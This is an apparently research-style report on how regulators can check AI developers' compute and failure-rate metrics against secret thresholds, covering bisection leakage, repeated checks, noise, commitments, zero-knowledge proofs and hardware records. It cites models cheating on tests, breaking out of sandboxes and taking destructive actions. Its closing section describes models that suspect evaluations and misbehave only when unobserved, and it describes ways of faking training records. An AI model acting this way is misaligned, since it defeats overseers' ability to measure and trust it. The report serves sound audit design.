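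Developers can also make a result depend on the limit by aiming for it. Economists use the term "bunching" for the resulting cluster of values just below a limit. For example, many French labour rules start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), found a sharp drop in the number of firms at that size.

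Outsiders can't yet tell whether AI developers bunch below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, because few companies publish exact compute figures. But developers have a similar incentive, and they can plan a training run's compute more precisely than most firms can plan their growth.

The legal limits are public, so a developer can check by itself whether it is below them. Bunching would matter if a regulator responded to it with a secret trigger for inspections. Suppose the trigger is 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a developer has stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁵, just below the legal limit of 10²⁶. On a 32-bit scale in units of 10¹⁸ operations, bisection takes nine rounds and reveals a range of 9.2 to 10.1 × 10²⁵, so the regulator can tell that the developer went almost to the limit. The comparison's answer alone, together with the developer's statement that it is below the legal limit, would have left a range of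 8.5 to 10 × 10²⁵.

Failure rates are also easy to influence. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts. The models' propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% with the baseline prompt to 8.5% with the strictest warning against cheating, although four models cheated more when warned. O’Rahilly and Kaviani got Claude models to leave their sandbox up to 96% less often with simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model.

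A developer that has guessed the limit can add such measures until its rate is just low enough to pass. This isn't cheating if the developer also uses the measures in its product. But its rate then depends mainly on where it thinks the limit is, so a distribution of past rates won't predict it.

### What outsiders know before the check

Outsiders often know a good deal about a model's training compute before any check takes place. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Meta reported that its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. When a developer publishes neither figure, analysts can still make a rougher estimate from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how much of their capacity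 the developer used.

Suppose outside analysts estimate that a company used between 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The true figure is 7 × 10²⁵, and the company compares it by bisection with a rival's 9 × 10²⁵. On the 32-bit scale, the first five bits of both numbers are 0, and the rival learns almost nothing new from them. The numbers first differ at the eighth bit, where the rival learns that the company used between 6.7 × 10²⁵ and 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

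Before the check, the rival knew the figure to within a factor of 4. The answer alone would have narrowed this to a factor of 2.25, and bisection narrows it to 1.25. The public estimate leaves less information to leak, but what remains is the precise figure, which is the part the company still has a reason to hide.

Results on one test can also help predict results on another. On Gray Swan's tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less often than GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheats less often than Gemini 4 Neon (0.8%, 1.1% and 8.0%). The models rank in the same order for how often attacks succeed against their safeguards on chemical weapons requests (1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7%) and biological weapons requests (2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%). A regulator that knew some of these rates could make a reasonable guess at the others.

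Three models are weak evidence, and the pattern has exceptions. Faisal reports that Google's newest models are among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads.

An earlier model can be a badly misleading guide to a new one, even when the same developer made both. In one of Anthropic's weakened-sandbox tests, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

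Suppose a regulator had based its quantile table on models like Mythos 5. The table puts only 1 model in 100 at a rate of 5% or less, and spreads those rates evenly between 0% and 5%. The regulator's secret trigger for an inspection is 2.0%. The trigger's label is 0.40% of the way up the quantile scale, and the label for Mythos 5.2 is 0.62% of the way up. The labels share their first eight bits, so the run takes nine rounds and reveals that the model's rate is between 2.9% and 3.9%. From the answer alone, the regulator would have learned only that the rate was above 2.0%. If the table had been accurate, only 1 run in 256 would have taken nine rounds or more.

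The rate of destructive actions also changed sharply between generations of Claude models. Claude Mythos Preview took such actions in 0.8% of cases, down from 25% two generations earlier, according to *Overview*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for the model.

Past results can also make cheating look rarer than it is. Kouremetis cites one audit that found cheating in 0.3% of all Cybench logs, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis's own test found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under the baseline prompt. These studies covered different models and didn't all use the same denominator, so they don't show that models came to cheat ten or a hundred times as often. But a regulator relying on the older figures would still have expected far lower rates than Kouremetis found.

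Imperfect detection also lowers the figures. AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A better monitor would raise the rates even if the models' behaviour stayed the same.

### What relabelling can repair

Bisection can work well on real metrics that aren't uniform if both parties know the distribution and relabel the values by their quantiles.

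Suppose both sides know that the metric is one of the five cheating rates, each equally likely. Each rate gets a fifth of the quantile scale, and the developer picks a random label within the fifth assigned to its metric. Two of the five rates are below 5.0%, so the threshold's label is at the 40% mark. With these labels, the average run takes 2 rounds instead of 3.6, and the transcript leakage falls from 1.35 bits to 0.41.

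The improvement mostly benefits models far from the limit. The labels for 50.9% and 62.8% are always above the halfway mark, so their runs stop after one round and the regulator can't tell the two rates apart. The label for 0.8% is always in the bottom quarter, where a label for 4.1% can also fall, so the regulator can't identify 0.8% with certainty either. But a label for 4.1% falls outside the bottom quarter three times in four, and then the regulator can identify the rate. It can identify 8.0% half the time.

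Relabelling also can't remove dependence between the metric and the threshold. The comparison of each model with its predecessor took seven rounds even though both numbers were already uniform. Relabelling doesn't solve the problem of developers aiming for a limit either, because they may change their behaviour when the limit, or their guess at it, changes.

The shortage of past models is a more ordinary problem but may be just as hard to solve. Suppose 5% of future models will have failure rates within a certain range. A random sample of 20 past models would have a 36% chance of containing none in that range. If it contained none, the regulator would have to guess how common such rates are.

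Older results become outdated in the time it takes to collect more models. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and had released Mythos 5.2 by 10 November. A regulator that used only the latest generation would have very few models, but including older generations might mix rates like 39% and 3%.

Even a perfect table can't protect every model equally. Without relabelling, if a model's cheating rate were 4.9% and the threshold were 5.0%, the comparison would take nine rounds, and the regulator would learn that the rate was either 4.8% or 4.9%. If the rate were 5.1%, the regulator would learn it exactly. Relabelling can spread out the labels where many models have similar rates, but rates whose labels are very close to the threshold's will still usually leak the most.

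Those developers also have the most to gain from privacy. A developer with a rate of 62.8% has already received the answer "exceeds", and loses little more if the regulator learns that its model cheats at least half the time. A developer with a rate of 4.9% would like to reveal only that it "does not exceed" the threshold, the same answer a developer with a rate of 0.8% would get. A garbled circuit would let it do that with about 2 kilobytes of messages.

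## What the answer reveals, once and repeatedly

A garbled circuit hides everything except the answer, but the answer itself reveals something about the metric. If the regulator assigns probability p to the metric exceeding the threshold, the answer reveals an average of h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, the binary entropy of p, as in the earlier calculation for bisection. The two possible answers can reveal very different amounts, because the less likely one is more informative.

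| Chance of "exceeds" | Average (bits) | If the answer is "exceeds" | If the answer is "does not exceed" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.64 | 0.01 |

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most 1 bit on average, so one check usually leaves most of a 32-bit metric hidden. One check can still reveal the metric exactly, for example if the threshold is a failure rate of 0% and the answer is "does not exceed", but repeated checks are the larger risk.

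### Finding the metric in 32 checks

Suppose a developer used 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the regulator can run as many checks as it likes at thresholds it chooses. The regulator first tries the midpoint of the 32-bit scale in units of 10¹⁸ operations, about 2.1 × 10²⁷, and gets the answer "does not exceed". It then tries the midpoint of the lower half, and so on, halving the remaining range with each check. After ten checks it knows that the figure is between 6.7 and 7.1 × 10²⁵, and after 32 it knows the exact number of units.

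A regulator that already has an outside estimate needs fewer checks. If analysts have put the figure between 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶, seven well-chosen thresholds narrow it to within about 1%.

The regulator can do this without breaking any rules, because an honest-but-curious regulator may enter any threshold it wants. Every run can still be secure, since the simulator guarantee covers only what the messages reveal beyond the answer. Thirty-two garbled comparisons take only about 64 kilobytes.

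*McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023) describes a tool that finds such sequences of inputs automatically. The user supplies the function as a logic circuit. The tool looks for an input that splits the remaining candidates as evenly as possible between the possible answers, so that any answer eliminates many of them. It runs the function with that input, discards the candidates that contradict the answer, and repeats.

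Given only the circuit for the millionaires' problem, the tool arrived at binary search. In about 100 trials with 64-bit numbers, it recovered the hidden number in 69 to 97 queries, with an average of 84.7. A perfect binary search takes 64, but the tool needs more because it can only estimate how evenly an input splits the candidates. The average attack took about three minutes.

Halving a range doesn't require software, so the tool would be more useful for a split metric, where the joint computation includes grading and the most revealing inputs may not be obvious. A developer could run it on the proposed circuit before agreeing to the check.

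### How an audit programme repeats itself

An ordinary audit programme can check the same number repeatedly, even though few regulators would openly run 32 checks on it in a row. California already collects related information on a regular schedule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If a regulator made quarterly checks of an unchanging failure rate, recorded in whole percentage points, and chose each threshold after hearing the previous answer, it would know the rate by the seventh check, 18 months after the first.

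Rates usually change when a developer releases a new version. If the new rate has little to do with the old one, the regulator has to start its search again. But if the rate never moves by more than one point between versions, a regulator that knows the old rate can find the new one with two checks, because only three values are possible.

Checks on different metrics can also narrow down a single number. Suppose a developer reports that attacks on its model succeed in no more than 5% of attempts, and also that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts exceeds 40%. If the attempts are independent, the second answer means the rate per attempt is above 3.3%. Together, the two answers confine the rate to between 3.3% and 5%, even if both thresholds are fixed and public.

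Several regulators can do the same by sharing answers. If five of them have secret thresholds of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, together they can place any rate up to 10% in a range two percentage points wide. Zinkus and colleagues mention the danger that an honest party may unwittingly deal with several colluding adversaries.

### Ten checks with and without bisection

In a single run with uniform numbers, bisection leaks an average of 1.28 bits beyond what the answer reveals. Over ten checks, the total for each kind of leakage depends on whether the metric and the thresholds change. The table gives the average total number of bits the regulator learns, assuming uniform 32-bit metrics.

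| Metric | Thresholds | From the answers | Added by bisection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same each time | Same random threshold each time | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Same each time | Ten random thresholds, drawn in advance | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Same each time | Chosen each time to halve the remaining range | 10 | 10 |
| New and independent each time | New random threshold each time | 7.2 | 12.8 |

If nothing changes, the nine repeats reveal nothing new. Ten thresholds drawn in advance reveal more, but their answers overlap. Once the regulator knows that a rate is below 20%, it learns nothing more from being told that the rate is below 60%. Ten fixed thresholds divide the scale into only 11 ranges, so their answers reveal at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, on average. Ten thresholds chosen one after another can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ranges.

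The choice of thresholds can therefore matter more than the choice of protocol. Bisection with thresholds drawn in advance reveals 4.7 bits in total, less than half of what a perfect protocol reveals to a regulator that chooses them as it goes. Bisection with thresholds chosen as the regulator goes is the worst combination, because each run reveals an average of 2 new bits, so the regulator needs only about 16 checks to find a 32-bit metric.

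When each check concerns a new metric, the total leak of 20 bits is spread over ten metrics, an average of 2 bits each. That average is low, but every run adds another chance of a severe leak. Bisection reveals about 1 in 500 uniformly distributed metrics to within a thousandth of the scale, so the chance that this happens to at least one metric is about 2% for ten metrics and 18% for 100.

### Evidence from salary surveys

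The best-studied case of disclosure through outputs is pay statistics. Between 2015 and 2017, Boston-area employers took part in surveys that used secure computation to measure the gender pay gap without collecting salaries in one place. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, calculated how much the resulting averages reveal about one contributor.

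With two contributors, the average reveals everything, since each can subtract their own salary from the total. Other contributors provide cover. If salaries are independent and follow the same normal distribution, and n people besides the target and the attacker take part, the target loses

½ log₂((n + 1)/n) bits.

The loss is 0.5 bits with one other contributor, 0.13 with five and 0.03 with 24. Using realistic salary data, Baccarini and colleagues found that with five other contributors, the loss is below 5% of the original uncertainty, and with 24 it is no more than 1%.

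Repeating the survey reveals more, even about people who have left. If everyone except one person takes part again with the same salary, subtracting the new total from the old one gives that person's salary exactly. Baccarini and colleagues found that replacing half of the other contributors best protects both those who stay and those who leave. With ten others, the second survey then adds about 31% to the loss from the first. These figures apply only if the salaries of those who take part twice haven't changed.

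A regulator could publish average failure rates across developers in the same way, but there are few frontier developers, and their numbers may differ much more than salaries do. The formula for normal distributions would be unreliable if one company's compute made up most of the total.

In a threshold check on one developer, there are no other contributors whose inputs could mask the developer's. The attacker, here the regulator, also has more control than it would over an average. Baccarini and colleagues proved that an attacker can't learn more from an average by changing their own contribution, because they can always subtract it, but in a comparison the regulator's choice of threshold determines what it learns.

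Zinkus and colleagues tested a function that combines the two. It averages a hidden salary with the attacker's and a large existing total, then tells the attacker only whether their own figure is below the new average. The attacker can vary that figure between queries. The tool needed an average of about 22 queries to recover roughly the upper half of the bits in a 36-bit salary, which reveals the salary range.

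### Comparing three or more developers

A regulator may want to know which of several companies has the most capable model. Cryptographic protocols can make this comparison too, and Wang and colleagues designed theirs for multiple parties. But the answer can reveal more, since a full ranking of three developers carries up to 2.6 bits and a ranking of ten carries up to 21.8. Companies can also learn more by pooling their scores. If the models ranked first and third scored 66 and 61, their developers can together tell that the second-ranked model scored between those numbers.

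The theory that supports bisection is less reassuring without cryptography. Comi and colleagues proved that, for two parties with uniform inputs, any function whose answers each cover a rectangle of the input table has a plain protocol with an average PAR of at most 4. But they also constructed a function of three k-bit numbers for which this bound fails badly.

Its table of inputs is a cube with 2^k cells along each side. Rods one cell wide and as long as the cube run through it in three perpendicular directions and fill three-quarters of the space. All the cells in a rod share one answer, and each cell outside the rods has its own answer. When a party says whether its number lies in a certain range, it cuts the cube along a plane, including any rods that cross the plane. To separate the single cells from the rods beside them, the protocol has to cut the rods into many short pieces. Comi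 and colleagues proved that the average PAR of every protocol built from such range questions grows at least in proportion to 2^k, even for uniform inputs.

This function has an enormous number of possible answers and is not a comparison, so the result doesn't show that comparing three developers' numbers leaks this much. Finding the largest of three numbers can take almost as few rounds as comparing two. The developers read out their bits one per round, starting with the most significant, and whenever at least one reads a 1, those that read a 0 drop out. If the numbers are uniformly random, one developer is left after an average of 2.3 rounds, compared with 2 rounds for two developers. Still, Comi and colleagues' result means that good average-case privacy for two parties can't be assumed to hold for three.

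### Fixing the thresholds or limiting the checks

The most direct defence is to fix the thresholds before the first check. The regulator can keep them secret by using a commitment, a cryptographic record that fixes a number without revealing it. With ten fixed thresholds, the answers reveal at most 3.5 bits on average instead of 10, and every answer remains correct. But the regulator then can't follow up with a check at 4% if a model just passes at 5%, or adjust the thresholds when better models appear.

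A milder rule would let the regulator choose freely from a coarse list, such as multiples of 5%. The regulator could then never narrow a rate to a range smaller than five percentage points, however often it asked. Similarly, when Zinkus and colleagues tested their tool on a function that reports averages only in ranges, it found the right range but couldn't distinguish the values within it.

A cap on the number of checks is also simple to enforce, at least technically. *Consumable Data via Quantum Communication* (2024) points out that trying a new input in a secure computation requires another run, so both parties must cooperate. A developer could stop after four checks a year, which would limit what the answers reveal to 4 bits a year on average.

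Four bits is a lot to reveal about a metric with few possible values, though. Six checks are always enough to find the exact result of a test with 43 runs. The cap also has to cover all regulators that might share answers, so they would have to divide the checks among themselves. A regulator that had used its last check before a serious incident would need the developer's permission to run another.

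### Adding noise to the answer

Noise leaves the regulator free to ask, but makes some answers wrong. Suppose the protocol adds random noise to a failure rate before comparing it with a limit of 5.0%. A common choice is Laplace noise, which pushes a number at least d in a given direction with probability

½ e^(−d/b),

where b sets the scale of the noise. The table applies this to three of the cheating rates published by Gray Swan and to a rate just below the limit.

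| True rate | Wrong answer if b is 0.25 points | Wrong answer if b is 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8% | Less than 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 4.1% | 1.4% | 20% |
| 4.9% | 34% | 45% |
| 8.0% | Less than 0.01% | 2.5% |

With the larger amount of noise, a model with a rate of 4.9% fails nearly half the time, and one with a rate of 5.1% passes just as often. The regulator could catch more violations by lowering its working threshold, but to catch a model at 5.0% with 99% probability, it would have to set the threshold at 1.1%. A model with a rate of 0.8% would then fail 37% of the time.

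*Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) looks for the best compromise between accuracy and privacy when participants will accept an output within a certain distance of the true one. That suits an average salary, which is still useful if it is off by a few dollars, but not a yes-or-no answer, which can't be slightly off.

Fresh noise also doesn't stop a patient regulator, which can repeat each question and go with the majority. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, give the number of queries needed for a binary search in which each answer is wrong with probability p. To find one of N values, it takes roughly

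log₂ N ÷ (1 − h(p))

queries, plus some more to make an error unlikely. If 10% of answers are wrong, a 32-bit metric takes about 60 checks instead of 32. If 25% are wrong, it takes about 170. Real noise would slow the search more as the threshold approached the metric, because more answers would be wrong there.

The protocol could instead draw the noise once and reuse it for every check on the same metric. A search would then find only the noisy number, however long it went on. But a developer that got a wrong answer would get it again on every retest of the same number.

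Differential privacy offers a more refined way to add noise. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. One of its methods, AboveThreshold, is a threshold check. It adds noise to the threshold once and to each new value, and stops the first time a noisy value reaches the noisy threshold (*The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited*, 2020). Until then, it can answer any number of queries with a fixed total privacy loss. According to *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024), this holds even if someone chooses later queries based on earlier answers.

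The method makes the answers less accurate. *Deciding Accuracy of Differential Privacy Schemes* (2020) gives a formula for how far a value has to be from the threshold for the answers to be reliable. For ten queries, a common privacy setting (ε = 1) and a 95% chance that all the answers are right, the distance is about 48 records. In a test with 1,000 runs, that is 4.8 percentage points, so with a limit of 5.0% the guarantee covers only rates of at most 0.2% or at least 9.8%.

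Even with this much noise, differential privacy at this setting is designed to hide whether any one of the 1,000 runs failed, while the developer wants to hide how many failed. Changing the result of one run can make a given set of answers at most 2.7 times as likely. But rates of 4.1% and 4.9% differ by eight runs, and changing eight runs raises that limit to about 3,000 times. Protecting that difference as strongly as a single run would take eight times as much noise.

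## Dishonest parties and false inputs

The leakage figures for bisection assume that both sides report their true bits. A regulator that reports false bits can learn the developer's whole metric in a single run if it answers second in each round.

Suppose the developer's score is 39 (100111) and the regulator's secret threshold is 40 (101000). An honest regulator replies with the bits of its threshold, so the exchange stops in the third round, where the two numbers first differ. A dishonest regulator can instead repeat each bit it hears, which keeps the exchange going until it has learned the whole score.

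| Round | Developer's bit | Honest reply | Copied reply | Scores still possible after copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32–63 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32–47 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 (stop) | 0 | 32–39 |
| 4 | 1 | – | 1 | 36–39 |
| 5 | 1 | – | 1 | 38–39 |
| 6 | 1 | – | 1 | 39 |

If the regulator copies each bit the developer reads out, the bits never differ, so the developer ends up revealing its entire score. With a secure comparison, a regulator needs 32 well-chosen checks to find a 32-bit metric, but copying takes only one, so a cap on the number of checks does not protect the score.

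The regulator can also influence the verdict. If it copies the developer's first three bits and then replies 0 to the developer's 1, the run ends with "exceeds", although 39 is below the real threshold. The developer can't prove that anything is wrong, because an honest regulator with a threshold between 32 and 35 would have sent the same bits.

Reversing the order gives the developer the advantage. If it answers second and copies every bit, it learns the threshold exactly and also passes, because a tie counts as "does not exceed".

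The privacy-approximation ratio doesn't cover this attack, because it counts the inputs that could have produced the messages if both parties followed the protocol. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that in auctions run by bisection, bidders do best by answering truthfully as long as the others do. In a threshold check, nobody wins an item or pays a price, so honesty isn't rewarded in the same way.

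### Stopping the copying

To prevent copying, the party that answers second has to choose its bit before it hears the other one, which it can do with a commitment. The regulator joins its bit to a long random string, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the result, and sends the hash to the developer. The developer then reads out its bit. The regulator reveals its bit and the random string, and the developer recomputes the hash to check that it matches the one sent earlier. Without the random string, the developer could work out the regulator's bit early by hashing 0 and 1 and seeing which hash matches.

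One commitment per round is enough. The regulator reaches the fourth round, for example, only if the first three bits matched, so the only bits it has learned are the ones it had already chosen. However it picks its next bit, it behaves like an honest regulator with some fixed threshold. It can still refuse to reveal its bit, but that only keeps the developer from learning the answer.

A typical hash has 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal digits, which would be tedious to read out over the phone. If the regulator commits to each of the 32 bits of its threshold in advance, it sends 1,024 bytes, the same amount as the gates of a garbled comparison. The protection also assumes that nobody can break the hash function, which is the kind of unproved assumption that bisection was meant to avoid. Officials who can meet in person could use sealed envelopes instead.

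### A range proof for a committed number

Commitments to bits don't stop a developer from entering a false number, such as 41 when its model failed in 62 of 1,000 test runs and the limit is 50. To prevent this, the regulator needs evidence that the number matches the test results, that the results came from a particular model, and that this model is the one in use.

The first tool is again a commitment, but of a kind that allows arithmetic. To commit to a number x, the developer picks a random number r and publishes

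C = gˣ · hʳ,

where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can work out which power of g gives h. C reveals nothing about x, and the developer can't later open it as a different number.

The regulator can turn this into a commitment to the margin below the limit without learning x. It divides g⁵⁰ by C, which gives

g⁵⁰⁻ˣ · h⁻ʳ.

If x is 41, the margin is 9. If x is 62, the margin is −12, which becomes a large positive number in the group's arithmetic, about 76 digits long in a common choice of group.

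The developer now gives a range proof, which shows that a committed number lies in a certain range. The developer commits separately to each bit of the margin, here 001001, then proves that each bit is 0 or 1 and that the bits add up to the margin when weighted by their place values. Six bits can't represent a 76-digit number, so a developer with 62 failures can't produce the proof. The developer needs a second range proof to show that x itself isn't negative.

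Each of these steps uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a simple version, each bit needs about 128 bytes, so a range proof for a 32-bit margin takes 4 kilobytes. Bulletproofs, a scheme that the cryptocurrency Monero adopted in 2018, needs 608 bytes. An ordinary computer can make one of these proofs in a few hundredths of a second.

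When the threshold is secret, the garbled circuit has to check that the developer's input matches its commitment. If the commitment is a SHA-256 hash, this check takes about 22,600 AND gates, while the threshold comparison takes 32. Adding the check increases the size of the tables from 1 kilobyte to about 0.7 megabytes, which is still a small file.

A range proof shows that the committed number is within the limit, but the developer could have made that number up. The developer can therefore also commit to the full list of 1,000 results and prove that it contains 41 failures. It can commit to the list with a Merkle root, a single hash that fixes the whole list but lets the developer open any entry separately.

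The regulator could then pick 100 runs at random and regrade their logs. If the developer had relabelled 20 failures as passes, this would uncover at least one of them about 88% of the time. But the sample also leaks information about the metric. If 4 of the 100 runs are failures, the regulator can estimate that the failure rate is between about 1% and 10%.

### Proving that the score came from the model

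The logs could come from a different model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) illustrates the basic problem with the example of an insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate on data the auditor chooses, but the company doesn't want to reveal the model. The company can give a zero-knowledge proof that the model has the required accuracy.

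A system for language models, which Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) present in *zkLLMPoT*, works like this:

1. The auditor decides how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights, the numbers that training has set.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights give the claimed score.
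5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is acceptable.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because a developer that saw the test first could train the model to do well on it and commit afterwards.

This design is not yet a threshold check, because the auditor sees the score. But the developer also sends a commitment to the score, so in principle the developer could give a range proof instead of revealing the score.

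Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They calculated these times by adding up measurements of the individual operations on one graphics processor, using artificial inputs with the right dimensions. The auditor can check a proof in under half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes. Committing to the weights takes about another two minutes per billion parameters, but the developer does this only once for each model.

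These times are for 512 tokens of text. A test with 1,000 runs of 10,000 tokens each would take about a month on the same processor, even if the time grew only in proportion to the amount of text. Many processors could share the work, but leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

The score is also simpler than most failure rates. By default, it measures how well the model predicts a given text. A safety check might measure the probability the model assigns to a refusal, which is different from observing what an agent does over an hour of work. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), newer systems can prove a whole generated answer at once rather than token by token. For an agent, the proof would also have to cover the replies from its tools and the program that grades its behaviour.

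### Is the tested model the deployed one?

Even a perfect proof about a committed model is of little use if customers get a different model. Liang and colleagues' proof applies to a copy of the model whose weights have been rounded to simplify the arithmetic, so even an honest developer may be running a slightly different version from the one in the proof.

*ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a design in which a bank proves that its model's fair-lending metrics meet thresholds agreed with the supervisor. The design requires a separate commitment to the model's weights, but the current software builds the weights into the proof system instead. The supervisor can confirm that a model produced the statistic and that the proof matches the verification key it holds, but without that commitment it can't independently check whether the model is the one the bank discloses elsewhere.

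For models that users download, a signature can link a developer's claims to the model file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about how a developer trained a model, attached to a hash of the exact file. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash and detect a substitution. The signature shows who made the claims, but the claims may still be false.

Users of most leading models never see the file, because the developer runs the model on its own servers. A verifier could instead rerun a random sample of real requests, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests. If a developer used a different model for 1% of requests, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The verifier would need access to the model and to users' requests, and would have to be sure that the developer hadn't left any requests out of the pool being sampled.

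A developer can lower a model's failure rate just by changing its instructions. A commitment therefore has to cover the model's instructions, filters and tools as well as its weights, and the developer has to renew it whenever any of these changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks.

Some dangerous behaviour may also occur before there is a final model to commit to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise when companies use models internally, often long before release. A check on the released version would come too late for those risks.

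### Hardware records and human inspectors

Hardware can help verify the developer's inputs. A secure enclave, an isolated area of a processor, can sign a statement that a particular test program ran on a particular model and produced a particular result. If the servers that answer customers sign similar statements, the regulator can compare the hashes of the tested and deployed models. The statements are evidence only about the machines that sign them, and the developer may have others. The regulator also has to trust the hardware and check that the test program measures the right thing.

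Special hardware could also track training compute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips produce receipts for their work. A developer would show that it hasn't trained a model above a compute limit by proving that none of its recorded workloads were part of such a training run, and that together the workloads account for the full capacity of its data centres.

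A developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations, the receipts and proof of idle time have to account for at least 87% of that capacity. This evidence can't rule out a run on rented chips in another country.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design in which a separate processor in a tamper-proof case makes these records and destroys its secret keys if someone tries to break in. The processor also has to avoid counting the same operations twice.

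Human inspectors can look for what the machines didn't record. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to compute allocation, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. An invoice for rented chips or a conversation with an engineer might reveal a training run that the developer left out of its declaration.

Inspection has limits too. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An inspector who has seen the training records also knows the metric and could announce the result of the comparison, like the trusted friend in the millionaires' problem.

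### How far proof of training has come

Training compute is harder to prove than a test score because the evidence has to cover months of work. Research on the problem began with proof of learning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as the idea that developers should prove they ran a particular training process, rather than just publish a hash of the final model.

The strictest approach is a zero-knowledge proof of every training step. Liang and colleagues compare several systems:

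| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkPoT | Training of a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| Confidential-DPproof | Training with a stated privacy guarantee | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation, without the training | 1.1 billion | 53 seconds |

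At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 training steps would take 2.8 years for a model with 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. zkLLMPoT is much faster because it proves only how well the finished model performs. It therefore gives no evidence of how many operations the developer used for training, although its name stands for a "proof of training".

A less demanding approach is to rerun parts of the training. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer saves the model's state at regular intervals and publishes a Merkle root of the saved states. The auditor chooses which intervals to replay only after the root is published, so the developer can't swap the saved states after learning which ones the auditor will check.

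Sampling works well if the developer faked many intervals, but hiding compute may require faking only one. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to declare 7 × 10²⁵. It could record a shorter run with one interval in which the weights jump to the values that the longer run produced. An auditor that replays 60 of 1,000 intervals would miss the jump 94% of the time, unless it also looked for unusually large changes between saved states. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, replaying 60 intervals would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

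*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a subtler version of this attack. The developer submits "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data, so a replay gives exactly the declared result. The auditor therefore has to inspect the code and data as well as rerun them. According to that report, replay is also unsuitable when the model generates its own training data during training, as in some reinforcement learning. California's limit of 10²⁶ operations includes reinforcement learning, so a replay could leave out some of the operations that count toward it.

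Proofs at the scale of leading models are therefore still out of reach. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training substantially harder to prove than inference (running a finished model). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Yonadav Shavit's judgement that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for this purpose. Shavit instead proposes that inspectors take logs from sampled chips and verify them on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

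### When the model suspects a test

Even a correctly computed score from the deployed model can mislead if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

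Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the runs it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, its measured failure rate is 0.8%. The model would pass a 5% limit, and every proof in the chain would be valid.

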